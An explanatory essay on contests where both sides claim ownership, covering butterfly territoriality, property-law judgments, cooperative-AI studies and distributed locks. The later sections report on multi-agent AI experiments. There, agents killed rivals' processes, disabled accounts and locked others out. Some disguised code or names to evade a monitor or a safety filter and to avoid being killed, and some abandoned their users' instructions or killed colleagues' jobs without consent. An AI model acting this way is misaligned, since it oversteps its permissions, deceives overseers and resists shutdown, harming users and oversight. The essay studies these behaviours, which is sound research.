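Takeuchi and colleagues propose that each male chases the other because it might be a receptive female. As the chase goes on, that possibility becomes less likely, and eventually one male gives up. It then flees, because whatever is still following it could be a predator. The other male is left with the territory, although neither was trying to drive the other away.

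Takeuchi and Muramatsu (2026), in *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies*, extend this idea to butterfly behaviour in general. They suggest that butterflies respond to other animals only according to how much those animals resemble a mate or a danger, with no separate category for rivals. A male that has met others at a site without being attacked may regard the place as safe, and so chase for longer than a newcomer would. By the same reasoning, two males familiar with a site would both be slow to flee, and would circle each other for a long time without either acting as an owner.

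#### Swallowtails and flapping specimens

Male Old World swallowtails sometimes grab each other in flight, which makes the species look like a poor candidate for this hypothesis. Takeuchi, Yabuta and Takasaki (2019) therefore chose it for a test in *Uncertainty about flying conspecifics causes territorial contests of the Old World swallowtail*. On a hilltop in Japan, they presented ten territorial males with dead butterflies flapped by a motor.

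The males touched fresh female specimens and then performed a courtship flight. With fresh male specimens, most kept touching the wings, in two cases for more than ten minutes. They showed no behaviour reserved for males, such as an attack or threat. They also reacted to fresh males for longer than to fresh females, perhaps because they can quickly recognise a female by scent but not a male.

This is relevant to Gilbert's hilltop experiment because the swallowtail he studied is closely related to the Old World species, and its males also lock legs in flight. The apparent long fight between two owners could have been two males repeatedly trying to identify each other. However, the flapping specimens could not respond, and a live male might reveal its sex by its behavior.

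Takeuchi and Muramatsu cite further support from black swallowtails. When experimenters coloured males to look like females, aerial encounters involving at least one of them lasted longer than those between two normal males. The hypothesis predicts this if a closer resemblance to a mate prolongs the chase.

#### Objections and replies

Male butterflies often respond differently to males and females. In an experiment with live specimens of the small butterfly *Pseudozizeeria maha*, males tried to copulate with females in 24 of 24 trials and with other males in only 4 of 20. Takeuchi and Muramatsu reply that this shows a preference for the more attractive partner, which does not require recognizing rivals.

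This reply makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since almost any difference in courtship can count as a preference. *Agonistic display or courtship behavior* concedes that its premise cannot be tested directly, but describes evidence that would rule the premise out, such as a territorial male that attacked intruding males and courted intruding females without rushing at the females first.

Takeuchi and Muramatsu report another objection from Pinto and Peixoto, who treated residents' tendency to keep a site as evidence that the encounters are real contests. Takeuchi and Muramatsu answer that residents would also win if they merely felt safer there and were slower to flee.

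Someone who favours the role-error explanation can accept much of this account. A male need not recognize a rival to follow a rule such as "keep going if you were already here". Takeuchi and colleagues agree that the chases determine which male gets the territory. Their hypothesis gives a different reason for the chases, but if a male's persistence depends on whether it has held the site, past possession could still explain why neither of two residents leaves.

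Mistaken courtship can explain only some of the double-residency experiments. Takeuchi and Muramatsu note that male dragonflies and damselflies, unlike butterflies, behave aggressively towards specimens of their own sex. Mistaken courtship also does not plausibly explain why cichlids ram and bite each other, or why pairs of great tits fight over a territory.

### How could an experiment separate the explanations?

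An experiment could give every animal the same amount of time on a site but vary what it experiences there. Suppose the first male always holds the contested site for four hours. The second also spends four hours on a site, under one of the four conditions listed below. The experimenters then release both males on the contested site. Except in the last row, both males have previously won contests against other opponents.

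| Second male's four hours | Role error | Growing value | Matched strength | Erroneous courtship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone on the contested site | Long fight | Long | Long | Long |
| Alone on a similar site elsewhere | Short | Short | Long | Short |
| On the contested site in a transparent chamber, watching the first male hold it | Short | Long | Long | Long |
| Alone on the contested site, after losing to the first male | Long | Long | Short | Long |

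The third row distinguishes knowing a site from having owned it. The second male can learn how often females visit, but he can also see that another male holds the site. The prediction for growing value assumes that he learns about as much by watching the site as he would by holding it. Kummer's second baboon was in a similar position. He watched the first male with the female, and he gave way.

The last row resembles the experiment by Bergman, Olofsson and Wiklund, in which former losers fought long contests only if they had met a female. So in speckled woods, prior possession by both sides does not seem to be enough to cause a long fight. This result may not apply to great tits or damselflies, or to butterflies that have held a site for days and have never lost to each other.

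Repeating the first treatment with stays of 15 minutes, one hour and 12 hours would show whether individual fights gradually get longer or whether fewer of the second males leave immediately. The experimenters could also vary the number of females each male met, so that two males had equal time on the site but different reasons to value it.

Growing value and erroneous courtship give the same predictions in the table, so another test is needed to tell them apart. Takeuchi and Muramatsu suggest placing a motionless male specimen near two males that are circling each other. If circling is an early stage of courtship, the circling males should be more likely to try to mate with the specimen than males that have not been circling.

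The experimenters would also have to record and analyse every encounter, including those in which one animal leaves immediately, because an animal that leaves without a fight may have stopped acting as the owner. Kokko and colleagues complain that most studies look only at fights. In one study of another cichlid, this excluded the 95 per cent of cases in which the intruder retreated. O'Connor and colleagues similarly left out the 32 trials in which the original male fled, since they could not tell whether it was giving way or still suffering from its time in the bucket.

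## What if the two sides use different rules for deciding who owns?

Two contestants can know the whole history of a site and still both claim it. Suppose a customer finds an envelope of cash on the floor of a shop, and nobody can trace the person who lost it. The customer thinks a lost thing belongs to whoever finds it, while the shopkeeper thinks it belongs to the owner of the place where it was found. They agree about where the envelope was and who picked it up, but disagree about which facts make someone the owner.

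Better observation helps only with mistakes of fact. The intruders in *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited* would start fewer fights if they could tell that a site already had an owner, but the customer and the shopkeeper already know the facts and disagree about the rule. Gilbert's swallowtails may have faced both problems. Even if each male had watched the other's visits, a first-occupant rule would have favoured one of them and a latest-occupant rule would have favoured the other.

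An experimenter could test whether a mistake of fact or a difference in rules led both sides to claim ownership by showing them the same complete history. If the cause was a mistake, one side should now give way. If both still claim ownership, they are probably using different rules. Different rules should also make the same two contestants clash every time the rules name different owners, whereas random mistakes would cause clashes only some of the time.

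### Two rules in one population

Suppose a share p of the population uses rule A and the rest use rule B, and nobody makes mistakes of fact. The rules favour different contestants in a share d of encounters. In each of those encounters, rule A makes one contestant the owner (call it X) and rule B makes the other the owner (Y). There are three possible results:

- X and Y use the same rule, so they agree and one of them leaves.
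- X uses rule A and Y uses rule B, so both claim.
- X uses rule B and Y uses rule A, so neither claims.

The second and third results each have probability p(1 − p). Both sides therefore claim ownership in p(1 − p)d of all encounters, and neither side does in the same fraction. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, each case makes up 5 per cent of encounters.

With V = 4 and C = 10, users of different rules average −0.5 in a disputed case, compared with 2 for users of the same rule. The same payoffs apply to Bourgeois and anti-Bourgeois, which are the extreme case because they disagree in every encounter (d = 1).

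The table shows what happens at d = 0.2 as rule A becomes more common.

| Share using rule A | Encounters in which both claim | Risk of a double claim for an A user | Risk for a B user | Mean payoff to an A user | Mean payoff to a B user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 70% | 4.2% | 3% | 7% | 1.85 | 1.65 |
| 90% | 1.8% | 1% | 9% | 1.95 | 1.55 |

Two individuals can both claim ownership only if they use different rules, and those who use the rarer rule are more likely to meet someone who uses the other one. The more common rule therefore spreads, as with Bourgeois and anti-Bourgeois, whether through selection or because individuals copy whoever does better. In this example, a rule spreads if more than half the population uses it at the start.

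Two populations that seldom meet can keep different rules. Suppose everyone in one uses rule A, everyone in the other uses rule B, and 10 per cent of encounters are between the populations. A member of the first population averages 1.95 by using rule A and would average 1.55 by switching to rule B. Members of each population do better by keeping their own rule as long as fewer than half of encounters are between the populations. The different rules cause losses in those encounters, because both sides claim ownership in 10 per cent of them.

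Populations could develop different ownership rules because they live under different conditions. In *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property*, DeScioli and Wilson (2011) had people compete for resources through avatars in a virtual world. When the resources lay in patches, the avatar that arrived first was more likely to win. When the resources were spread evenly, costly fights were rare and no such convention appeared. A person used to patches might therefore expect others to respect first arrival, even though a person used to evenly spread resources might never have learned to do so.

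### Ownership against strength

Two clearly visible cues can also favour different contestants, as when an intruder is larger than the owner. *Multiple asymmetry and concord resolutions of a conflict* (Eshel and Sansone, 2001) models a population whose members differ in size and in whether they own a territory. Only owners can reproduce in the model, so selection favours whatever lengthens an individual's time as an owner.

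Priority for owners can be evolutionarily stable in this model despite differences in size. Priority for the stronger side tends to replace it, at least in part, when:

- habitats become scarcer
- potential intruders have less time to live
- the loser of a fight suffers less harm
- owners live longer

These conditions make sense from the point of view of a large intruder. If it leaves, it may die before finding another site, and the current owner is unlikely to die soon and leave the site empty. If it fights, it has less to fear from losing.

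Eshel and Sansone combine all these influences into a single number, the concord coefficient. At a critical value, only a rule that gives priority to the stronger individual can prevail. Below that value, no priority rule is stable, so the population does not settle on either cue and some fights become unavoidable, first among low-ranking individuals.

Differences in strength can help one rule spread. Suppose some individuals follow "the owner wins" and the rest follow "the larger wins". The rules disagree only when the intruder is larger, so in every double claim the larger contestant is the one following "the larger wins". If larger contestants win 70 per cent of fights, the larger intruder loses 0.2 on average in a double claim, and the smaller owner loses 5.8. "The larger wins" then spreads once 22 per cent of the population follow it, instead of the 50 per cent needed when both contestants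 are equally likely to win.

### Finders and landowners

In many human property disputes, the facts are clear but the rule is not. In *People's Judgments About Classic Property Law Cases*, DeScioli and Karpoff (2015) asked people online who owned the found object in each of ten court cases. A separate group of about 60 people judged each case, all from the same short description.

The last column of the table, calculated from their results, gives the chance that both sides would claim if two randomly chosen participants took the places of the finder and the opponent and each stood by the judgement they had given.

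| Case | Object | Participants who chose the finder | Court's decision | Chance of a double claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges v. Hawkesworth (1851) | Cash on a shop floor | 75% | Finder | 19% |
| McAvoy v. Medina (1866) | Wallet on a table in a barbershop | 56% | Barber | 25% |
| Durfee v. Jones (1877) | Cash in the lining of a safe | 20% | Finder | 16% |
| South Staffordshire Water Co. v. Sharman (1896) | Rings at the bottom of a pool | 8% | Landowner | 7% |
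| Danielson v. Roberts (1904) | Gold coins in a henhouse | 9% | Finders | 8% |

The participants had nothing to gain from their answers. People in a real dispute may prefer whichever rule favours them, which would make double claims more common and leave fewer objects unclaimed.

Judges disagreed too. In 1904 the Supreme Court of Oregon gave the henhouse coins to the two boys who had found them while cleaning it. The same court gave a landowner the gold-bearing quartz that a tenant had dug up. There the judge reasoned that the quartz was mislaid rather than lost, because someone had hidden it on purpose, and that mislaid things go to the landowner.

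The ten cases differ in several ways at once, so they can't show which difference affected people's judgments. DeScioli, Karpoff and De Freitas (2017) tested three legal principles directly in *Ownership Dilemmas*. People were more likely to favour the finder in a public space than in a private one. There was mixed evidence that they were less likely to favour a finder who worked for the landowner. Whether the object lay above or below ground made no detectable difference, although courts have relied on that distinction.

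People often do not notice that others use a different rule for deciding who owns something. In *People Have Systematically Different Ownership Intuitions in Seemingly Simple Cases*, Zhang, Bloom and Jara-Ettinger (2024) showed 120 American adults simple events in which an object might have changed hands. The participants agreed about some events and disagreed sharply about others. Their answers suggested at least two intuitive theories of ownership, one based on what people intend and the other on who physically holds the object. Another 120 adults overestimated how much people would agree. Someone unaware of this difference may mistake an honest rival for a thief.

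### Learning agents with different standards of fairness

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied a similar clash between AI agents. They were thinking of companies that train negotiating agents separately and then let them deal with each other. In their simplest game, two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

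An agent that wants the largest total will choose B, which yields 5 instead of 4. An agent that cares most about the worse-off player will choose S, which gives that player 2 instead of 1. Both standards are impartial, and each works well between two agents that share it, but if the agents use different standards, they both get nothing. A coin toss between B and S gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average, which is best if the aim is to maximise the product of their payoffs, but this is a third standard that the agents could disagree about.

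Stastny and colleagues also used a game closer to a dispute over resources, in which two agents move around a grid and collect coins. The agents can take some coins only together, which yields the largest total but benefits one agent more. Of the other coins, each agent can take only those of its own colour. Under a standard based on equality, the agent that gains less may sometimes take a coin of its own colour without retaliation, but under a standard based only on the total, it should not take one.

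The researchers trained agents with two learning algorithms, then paired some with their training partners and others with agents trained separately. In two comparison games, each with a single cooperative outcome, separately trained agents typically cooperated. In the two games with rival standards, they did slightly worse than partners trained together if they had the same standard, and much worse if they had different ones. Any outcome that was best by one of the standards received a full score, so low scores meant that the agents had failed to cooperate at all.

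One of the algorithms produces agents that punish a partner that stops cooperating. In the coin game, these agents punished some of their partner's moves as cheating, even though the partner was following its own impartial standard. An owner makes the same kind of mistake when it attacks a rival that follows a different rule of ownership.

#### Flexible agents

Stastny and colleagues then gave agents a set of acceptable standards. If an agent detects that its partner is following a different standard, it picks again at random from its own set. It punishes only behaviour that it can't explain as following a different standard. In the simple game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no standard in common.

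Accepting either standard has a drawback, because a flexible agent ends up following the one its partner insists on. The table shows the payoffs for the simple game, with the first player's payoff listed first. These figures leave out the rounds lost before the agents agree, and assume that two flexible agents settle on B and S equally often.

| | Second player insists on S | Second player accepts either |
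|---|---|---|
| **First player insists on B** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **First player accepts either** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Each player does better by insisting if the other is flexible, and by being flexible if the other insists. This is the structure of the hawk-dove game, so the players face the original contest again, this time over who will be flexible.

The agents in these experiments were small, played two-player games, and knew each other's rewards. The experiments also predate agents built on large language models, which can discuss a disagreement and have learned many human conventions from text.

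#### Language models

*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a test of cooperation for language models based on the board game Diplomacy, includes a bargaining problem about territory. On a small example board, two players border the same neutral province. Peace is stable whichever player takes it, but each prefers the peace in which it owns the province. The example proves that rival solutions exist, but it does not show that language models fail to choose between them.

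*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a game in which two players, who can't communicate, each assign every disk on a board either to themselves or to the other player. If they agree on a disk, the player they chose gets its value. If both claim it, or neither does, each loses 20 per cent of the disk's value. The study paired the models' choices with choices that students had made in an earlier study. GPT-oss-120B, the larger of two OpenAI open-weight models, had few such mismatches and did about as well as a program that gives each disk to the nearest player. Longer reasoning didn't improve the results.

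Nearness may work here because both humans and models find it natural. Aharon and colleagues prove that if each player finds a different solution most natural, there may be no solution that stands out to both. In their other tests, models from the same family coordinated better than mixed groups, and humans relied on cultural cues more than models did.

However, different models do not necessarily have incompatible rules. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, a 2026 study of negotiation, provides evidence that mixed pairs do not generally do worse. When their goals conflicted strongly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini together achieved 79.8 per cent of the best joint result, compared with 68.2 per cent for two copies of GPT-5 Mini and 63.7 per cent for two copies of Sonnet. The mixed pair's advantage shrank as the goals became more compatible. Unlike the agents used by Stastny and colleagues,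 these models had not been trained to follow opposing standards.

The survey *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) reports that language models can also develop shared conventions by interacting. In one set of experiments it covers, a small group that always pushed for a different convention could convert everyone else once the group passed a critical size. The majority's advantage in the two-rule example is therefore less secure against agents that never switch.

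A newcomer could avoid conflict by learning the local rule. *Reading the Room* (2026) tests this in a community of debating agents. Newcomers aren't told the community's norm, but must follow it to see the others' answers. The models that were better at following norms also copied more unnecessary behaviour, and kept doing so despite explicit penalties.

Agreement in everyday encounters is weak evidence that two agents use the same ownership rule. If two rules disagree in 2 per cent of encounters, a test of 34 random encounters has an even chance of missing the difference. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) similarly argues that different social processes can sustain the same visible behaviour in populations of language models.

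## Do software and AI agents clash over resources that each treats as its own?

Two AI agents make a double claim if each acts as the rightful holder of the same file, task, account or machine, neither gives way, and the dispute causes some loss. Agents that share a workspace can also interfere with each other without claiming anything. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 copies of one model that began building a game at the same moment. Eighteen of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch (a separate line of changes to the code), but none was defending a name it already held.

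Anthropic also describes agents overusing a shared job queue. The agents wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second, and in one run the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. The agents competed for capacity, but none acted as if it owned the queue. When two agents both claim a resource, by contrast, each undoes or blocks the other's work and treats the other as the one interfering.

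### Wikipedia's bots

Wikipedia's bots are programs that make routine edits, such as correcting spelling or removing vandalism. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) counted how often bots reverted each other's edits in 13 language editions between 2001 and 2010. On the English edition, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, compared with 3 times for the average human. The bot average was 24 on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese.

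Bots also make far more edits than people do, and a smaller share of their edits were reverts. But their disputes were unusually slow and evenly matched. Reverts typically came about a month apart, and some exchanges lasted years. On the English edition, 20 per cent of bot exchanges of more than five reverts were fast and one-sided, compared with 43 per cent of human exchanges of that length.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, replied that a revert doesn't show that two bots are in conflict. Their main example is Addbot, which reverted 146,614 contributions by other bots in 20 days in March 2013. Addbot was deleting links between language editions because a central database, Wikidata, now stored them. Its operator had asked Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group for permission, and the group agreed within two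 days. The method that Tsvetkova and colleagues used would have counted these reverts as conflict, though they happened after the period studied.

Geiger and Halfaker replicated the earlier analysis, examined the context of the reverts, and found that the overwhelming majority were routine or even collaborative work. They accept that bots can conflict, but point out that readers can't tell why from a log of reverts. Two programmers may disagree about whether to remove certain images, or they may agree on removal but disagree about which images qualify. An angry programmer might even write a bot to undo a rival's edits.

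The two papers agree that the reverts happened, and Geiger and Halfaker have the better evidence about how to interpret them. Even the genuine disputes were probably not double claims. Most of the reverts came from bots that maintained links between languages, and Tsvetkova and colleagues suggest that the editions' different naming rules caused them. Such a bot restores the link that its program calculates, regardless of who edited the page first. It has no rule about owners and intruders, so it can't be mistaken about which it is. Tsvetkova and colleagues also believe that these conflicts ended once Wikidata took over the links in 2013.

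### Three agents and one backend

The closest thing to a double claim among AI agents comes from an Anthropic evaluation based on behaviour the company had seen in real use. In each episode, three copies of the same Claude model worked on separate machines. Anthropic instructed each copy to rewrite the same backend (the part of an application that runs on a server) in a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model, each lasting up to four hours.

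Every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled each other's accounts and ran scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes. Some disguised their code as another agent's. One copy of Claude Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust backend identify itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would leave it alone.

How these fights ended depended on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce, although in some of them one agent locked the others out before restoring their access. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

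Several groups of Mythos 5 agents settled who owned the codebase with a tournament that compared the performance of the three versions. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers then conceded and abandoned their users' instructions. The agents invented this convention during the fight, which the animals in the models of contests cannot do.

Ownership was ambiguous in this evaluation, and all three agents acted as if they were entitled to decide what ran on the server. None made a role error in the strict sense, because none of them was the real owner. Like Gilbert's hilltop swallowtails, each had accurate information about its own history but none about the others'.

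The evaluation also can't show that the rival claims caused the fights. The agents had incompatible goals, and an agent that knew the backend was a colleague's responsibility might have fought just as hard to finish its task. To test this, Anthropic would have needed a comparison group in which only one agent had reason to think it was in charge.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 describes a similar clash in a slightly broken scaffold, the software that runs the agents. Many independent agents killed others that shared their resources, and tried to avoid being killed themselves by giving their processes misleading names and launching decoys. Some also disguised their vocabulary, because they wrongly thought that a safety filter was killing their processes when it detected certain keywords. These agents defended themselves without knowing what was killing their processes, so a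 determined defence doesn't prove that an agent has recognised a rival claimant.

### Claimed tasks and locks

In many coding projects, one person runs all the agents and wants them to divide the work. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, first gave its agents equal status and a shared file for claiming tasks, with a lock meant to stop two agents from claiming the same one. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held locks for too long or failed to release them, and that 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three.

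This was almost the reverse of a double claim. The locks made it clear which agent had the right to proceed, but that agent was often no longer using its lock, and the rest waited. Some agents ignored the rule and changed the file without a lock, but Lin doesn't describe any of them defending a claim against another agent. When Cursor replaced the locks with a system that only rejected out-of-date changes, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe edits.

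Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a different problem that arose when Cursor required every change to be free of errors. A single mistake could hold up the whole project, so many agents left their own tasks to fix it and overwrote each other's work. Cursor got better results by having planning agents assign the tasks. It also stopped trying to prevent every overlap, because agents that edited the same file usually resolved the conflict quickly.

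Locks worked better in Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Each of 16 agents claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system git rejected the second claim, and that agent had to choose another task. This is the Bourgeois convention, but software enforces the retreat, so the second agent had to give way even if it was willing to fight.

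The arrangement failed when the agents had to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel with an established compiler and leaving a different random selection of files to each agent. That gave them different bugs to work on, much as more empty territories would reduce contests between animals. Carlini mentions no agent that tried to protect its own fix, so this looks like an accidental collision rather than a fight over ownership.

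Agents can also avoid disputes by working on separate files. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game over 12 hours. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often proposed conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by sticking to files they had written themselves. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted. The experiment didn't test whether agents stayed out of a file because another agent had written it.

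Poor teamwork alone is weak evidence that agents are making rival claims to a resource. *CooperBench* (2026) found that coding agents that were supposed to cooperate did much worse than a single agent given the same total workload.

### Agents that work for different people

Disputes over ownership seem more likely when agents serve people who want different things. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested this in *Worse Together* with 77 scenarios across four settings, using up to five models per setting. They compared teams in which each user had their own agent with a single coordinator agent that served everyone.

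In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, while a coordinator achieved 64 per cent. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 per cent.

Agents sometimes killed or scaled down a colleague's job without consent. This happened between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode with the GPT and Qwen models, 0.59 times with Sonnet 5 and never with Opus 5. The budget was shared, but each job had a clear owner, so an agent that killed a colleague's job was more like an intruder that knows it is not the owner and attacks anyway. Episodes with such takeovers usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario, so the group often gained from takeovers that the job's owner would have objected to.

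Larger teams had the opposite problem. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.6-sol. Paliskara and colleagues think no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs should come first. This may resemble a contest in which the two sides use different ownership rules and neither claims the prize.

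#### A clinic where newcomers should win

In another setting, urgent patients called a clinic whose calendar was already full. To give one of them an appointment, an agent had to rebook a routine patient. The correct rule was closer to anti-Bourgeois, since the patient who already held the slot was supposed to give it up.

Many agents were too reluctant to move a routine appointment to make room for an urgent patient. Booking a later day instead accounted for 75 per cent of the urgent patients that Opus 5 teams failed to see in time when each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, and 57 per cent when the facts arrived over several calls. A clear instruction to book urgent patients the same day, together with advice on following up information, raised the teams' success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. The coordinator achieved 84.3 per cent without these instructions, so it too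 was sometimes reluctant.

#### Shared orders

Personal AI assistants that managed a joint food order or booking often overrode each other. In each scenario, one user had made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. Across the four models tested, 65 to 77 per cent of episodes had at least one assistant make an edit that went against that request.

The agents failed mainly because they placed orders before they had seen the request, rather than because they disagreed about who had the right to place the order. The request had nearly always been sent to them, but it was in front of them at checkout only 47 to 67 per cent of the time. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 episodes without changing anything, agents honoured the request in 46 per cent of them. Allowing only one agent to check out raised this to just 47 per cent, while making the agent read all its messages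 before checking out raised it to 73 per cent.

In the last setting, four users each wanted a code change accepted before a deadline, and there wasn't time to test all four. Teams achieved 81 per cent of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78 per cent with Sonnet 5, compared with 92 and 93 per cent for the coordinators. Opus 5 teams did better than the coordinator when the experimenters told every agent the order of priority, even though no one enforced it.

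### How far does the comparison with animals hold?

The error rate θ corresponds fairly clearly to the probability that an agent arriving second believes the resource is its own, perhaps because its information is out of date or because two people have given the same job to different agents. In Anthropic's backend evaluation, the instructions effectively set θ to 1.

However, the models of animal contests involve two animals, while an AI project may involve dozens of agents. Suppose one agent owns a task and 19 others come across it, each with a 5 per cent chance of mistaking it for their own. If their errors are independent, there is a 62 per cent chance that at least one will make a rival claim. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, as the shared branch name suggests. If the 19 were always either all right or all wrong, the chance of a rival claim would fall to 5 per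 cent, but all 20 agents would then claim the task.

#### Who pays for the fight?

The value V could be what a finished task is worth to the user, and the cost C could include wasted computing, lost work or a broken service. These losses usually fall on the agent's user or employer, whereas an animal bears its own injuries. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on how far its training or instructions make it take those losses into account.

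We can add this to the hawk-dove game by supposing that an agent counts only a share k of the harm C from losing a fight. When it challenges an owner that will fight over a resource of value V, it expects to gain (V − kC)/2. With V = 4 and C = 10, an agent that counts a quarter of the harm expects to gain 0.75 but loses 3 on average. Once k falls below 0.4, agents expect to gain by challenging owners, so the Bourgeois convention collapses.

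Ignoring part of the cost can also increase fighting even when the convention survives. At an error rate of 0.5, counting only half the cost raises the share of encounters that become fights from 18 to 50 per cent, because contestants that believe they are owners then always escalate.

#### Retries as a reserve

An agent's reserve strategy is how long it would keep trying if a rival kept undoing its work. The limit could be a number of retries, a spending cap or a deadline. Some systems have no limit. Carlini's agents ran in a loop that started a new session whenever the last one finished, and a Wikipedia bot can keep restoring its version for years.

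Copies of an agent are also likely to have the same limit, so two of them would both reach it, just as two animals with the same fixed reserve would both run out. If the limit were 60 attempts at $0.25 each, each user would spend $15, even on a task worth only $10.

Natural selection shapes an animal's reserve only if the animal sometimes has to use it. Similarly, an agent that trains alone never learns how long to hold out against a rival. It may learn to persist when a test fails or a program crashes, and then treat another agent as one more obstacle. This would explain why Anthropic's agents attacked so quickly, but the evaluation didn't examine how their training had produced this behavior.

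Training agents together could ease or worsen their conflicts, depending on what developers reward. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* notes that parallel copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can conflict because each can change files the others are using. If developers rewarded each agent only for its own task, joint training might make agents better at fighting. Rewarding them for the group's total output would give each agent a reason to yield when another's work was worth more.

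#### What agents can do that animals can't

Agents can explain their instructions to each other, which would reveal many double claims immediately. In the shared-budget setting, messaging raised the score of Opus 5 teams from 7 to 30 per cent. But in the clinic, where agents could also read shared notes, Opus 5 teams scored 81 per cent without direct messages and 70 per cent with them. Agents can also mislead each other, as happened with the disguised backend.

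Two agents may work for the same person, who can decide between them. In many of the backend episodes that ended in a truce, the agents asked for a human to intervene. People can also stop an agent that won't stop itself, which has no equivalent in a contest between two butterflies. For example, any Wikipedia administrator can temporarily block a malfunctioning bot.

An agent with enough control over a machine can end a dispute by locking its rival out. This may take only a few commands, so the agent that acts first may win even if the other would have persisted much longer. Neither the hawk-dove game nor the war of attrition describes such a contest well, because both assume that a fight between two determined sides is long or damaging.

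### An experiment on double claims

No study has directly tested what happens when two AI agents each believe they own the same resource. An experiment could give two agents incompatible changes to make to the same service and vary only what the agents are told about who maintains it. The table shows what to expect if agents respect ownership and what to expect if they try only to finish their tasks.

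| What the experimenters tell the agents | Agents respect ownership | Agents care only about their tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Both hear that the first agent is the maintainer | The second gives way or asks permission | Long clash |
| Each hears that it is the maintainer itself | Long clash | Long clash |
| Each hears that the other is the maintainer | Neither makes its change without asking | Long clash |

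The first two rows provide the comparison that the backend evaluation lacks. Another group of agents could receive compatible tasks, to test whether two agents that each believe they are in charge clash even when both could succeed.

Experimenters could also check what each agent believed before the fight, which is very difficult with animals. They could copy an agent just before it met its rival and ask the copy who had the final say over the service, so that the question would not affect the original.

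Halfway through some of the clashes, the experimenters could show both agents the full set of instructions, including a note that one assignment was a mistake, to see whether the mistaken agent withdraws. They could also charge each agent for the damage it causes, taking the amount from its budget, to test whether agents then yield sooner.

The experiment would mainly measure how long it took one side to give way and how often each agent reverted the other's work or locked the other out. With 120 episodes per condition, as in Anthropic's evaluation, if 40 per cent of clashes were still unsettled after an hour in one condition and 60 per cent in another, the difference would be about three times its standard error. The experimenters should repeat the test with pairs of different models, since two copies of one model may be unusually likely to make the same mistake or agree on the same solution.

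## What can stop two AI agents from both acting as owner?

Computer engineers have long dealt with a similar fault. When several machines share a file, programmers often protect it with a lock, a record that lets only one machine at a time change it. But a machine that crashes while holding the lock could keep the others out forever. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed rights that expire after a set time unless the holder renews them. Gray and Cheriton used leases to keep copies of files consistent, and engineers now use them for locks too.

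A lease solves the problem of crashed holders, but it can also expire while its holder is only slow. A second machine may then take the lease while the first still acts as owner. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) explains how this can corrupt a file even if the lock service, the program that grants leases, works perfectly.

### A 30-second lease and a 40-second stall

Suppose agent A takes a 30-second lease on a shared file, reads the file and stalls for 40 seconds, perhaps while it waits for an overloaded model to respond. Each time the lock service grants a lease, it also issues a number higher than the last, which Kleppmann calls a fencing token. The agents send their tokens with every write, and the file server keeps the highest one it has received.

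| Second | Event | Who holds the lease | Who acts as owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A gets the lease and token 33, reads the file and stalls | A | A |
| 30 | A's lease expires | Nobody | A |
| 31 | B gets the lease and token 34 | B | A and B |
| 35 | B writes with token 34, and the server accepts | B | A and B |
| 40 | A wakes and writes with token 33, and the server refuses because 33 is lower than 34 | B | A and B |

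The tokens limit the loss to A's own work. Without them, A would overwrite B's work with a version based on the file as it was at second 0, and neither agent would see an error.

The token does not prevent A's role error. The server follows a preset rule that the newest grant wins, so A's willingness to fight makes no difference.

The server has to make the check when the write arrives. Having A check the time before writing would work in this example, but A might stall again between the check and the write. The network could also delay the write after A sends it. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which messages arrived about 90 seconds late.

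Even then, the server needs a way to detect the newer grant. If it only compares tokens and B does not contact it until second 45, it will accept A's write at second 40. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes two checks available to servers that use Chubby, Google's lock service. A server can check a token against Chubby's own records, which would show at once that A's is out of date, or compare it with the most recent token it has received.

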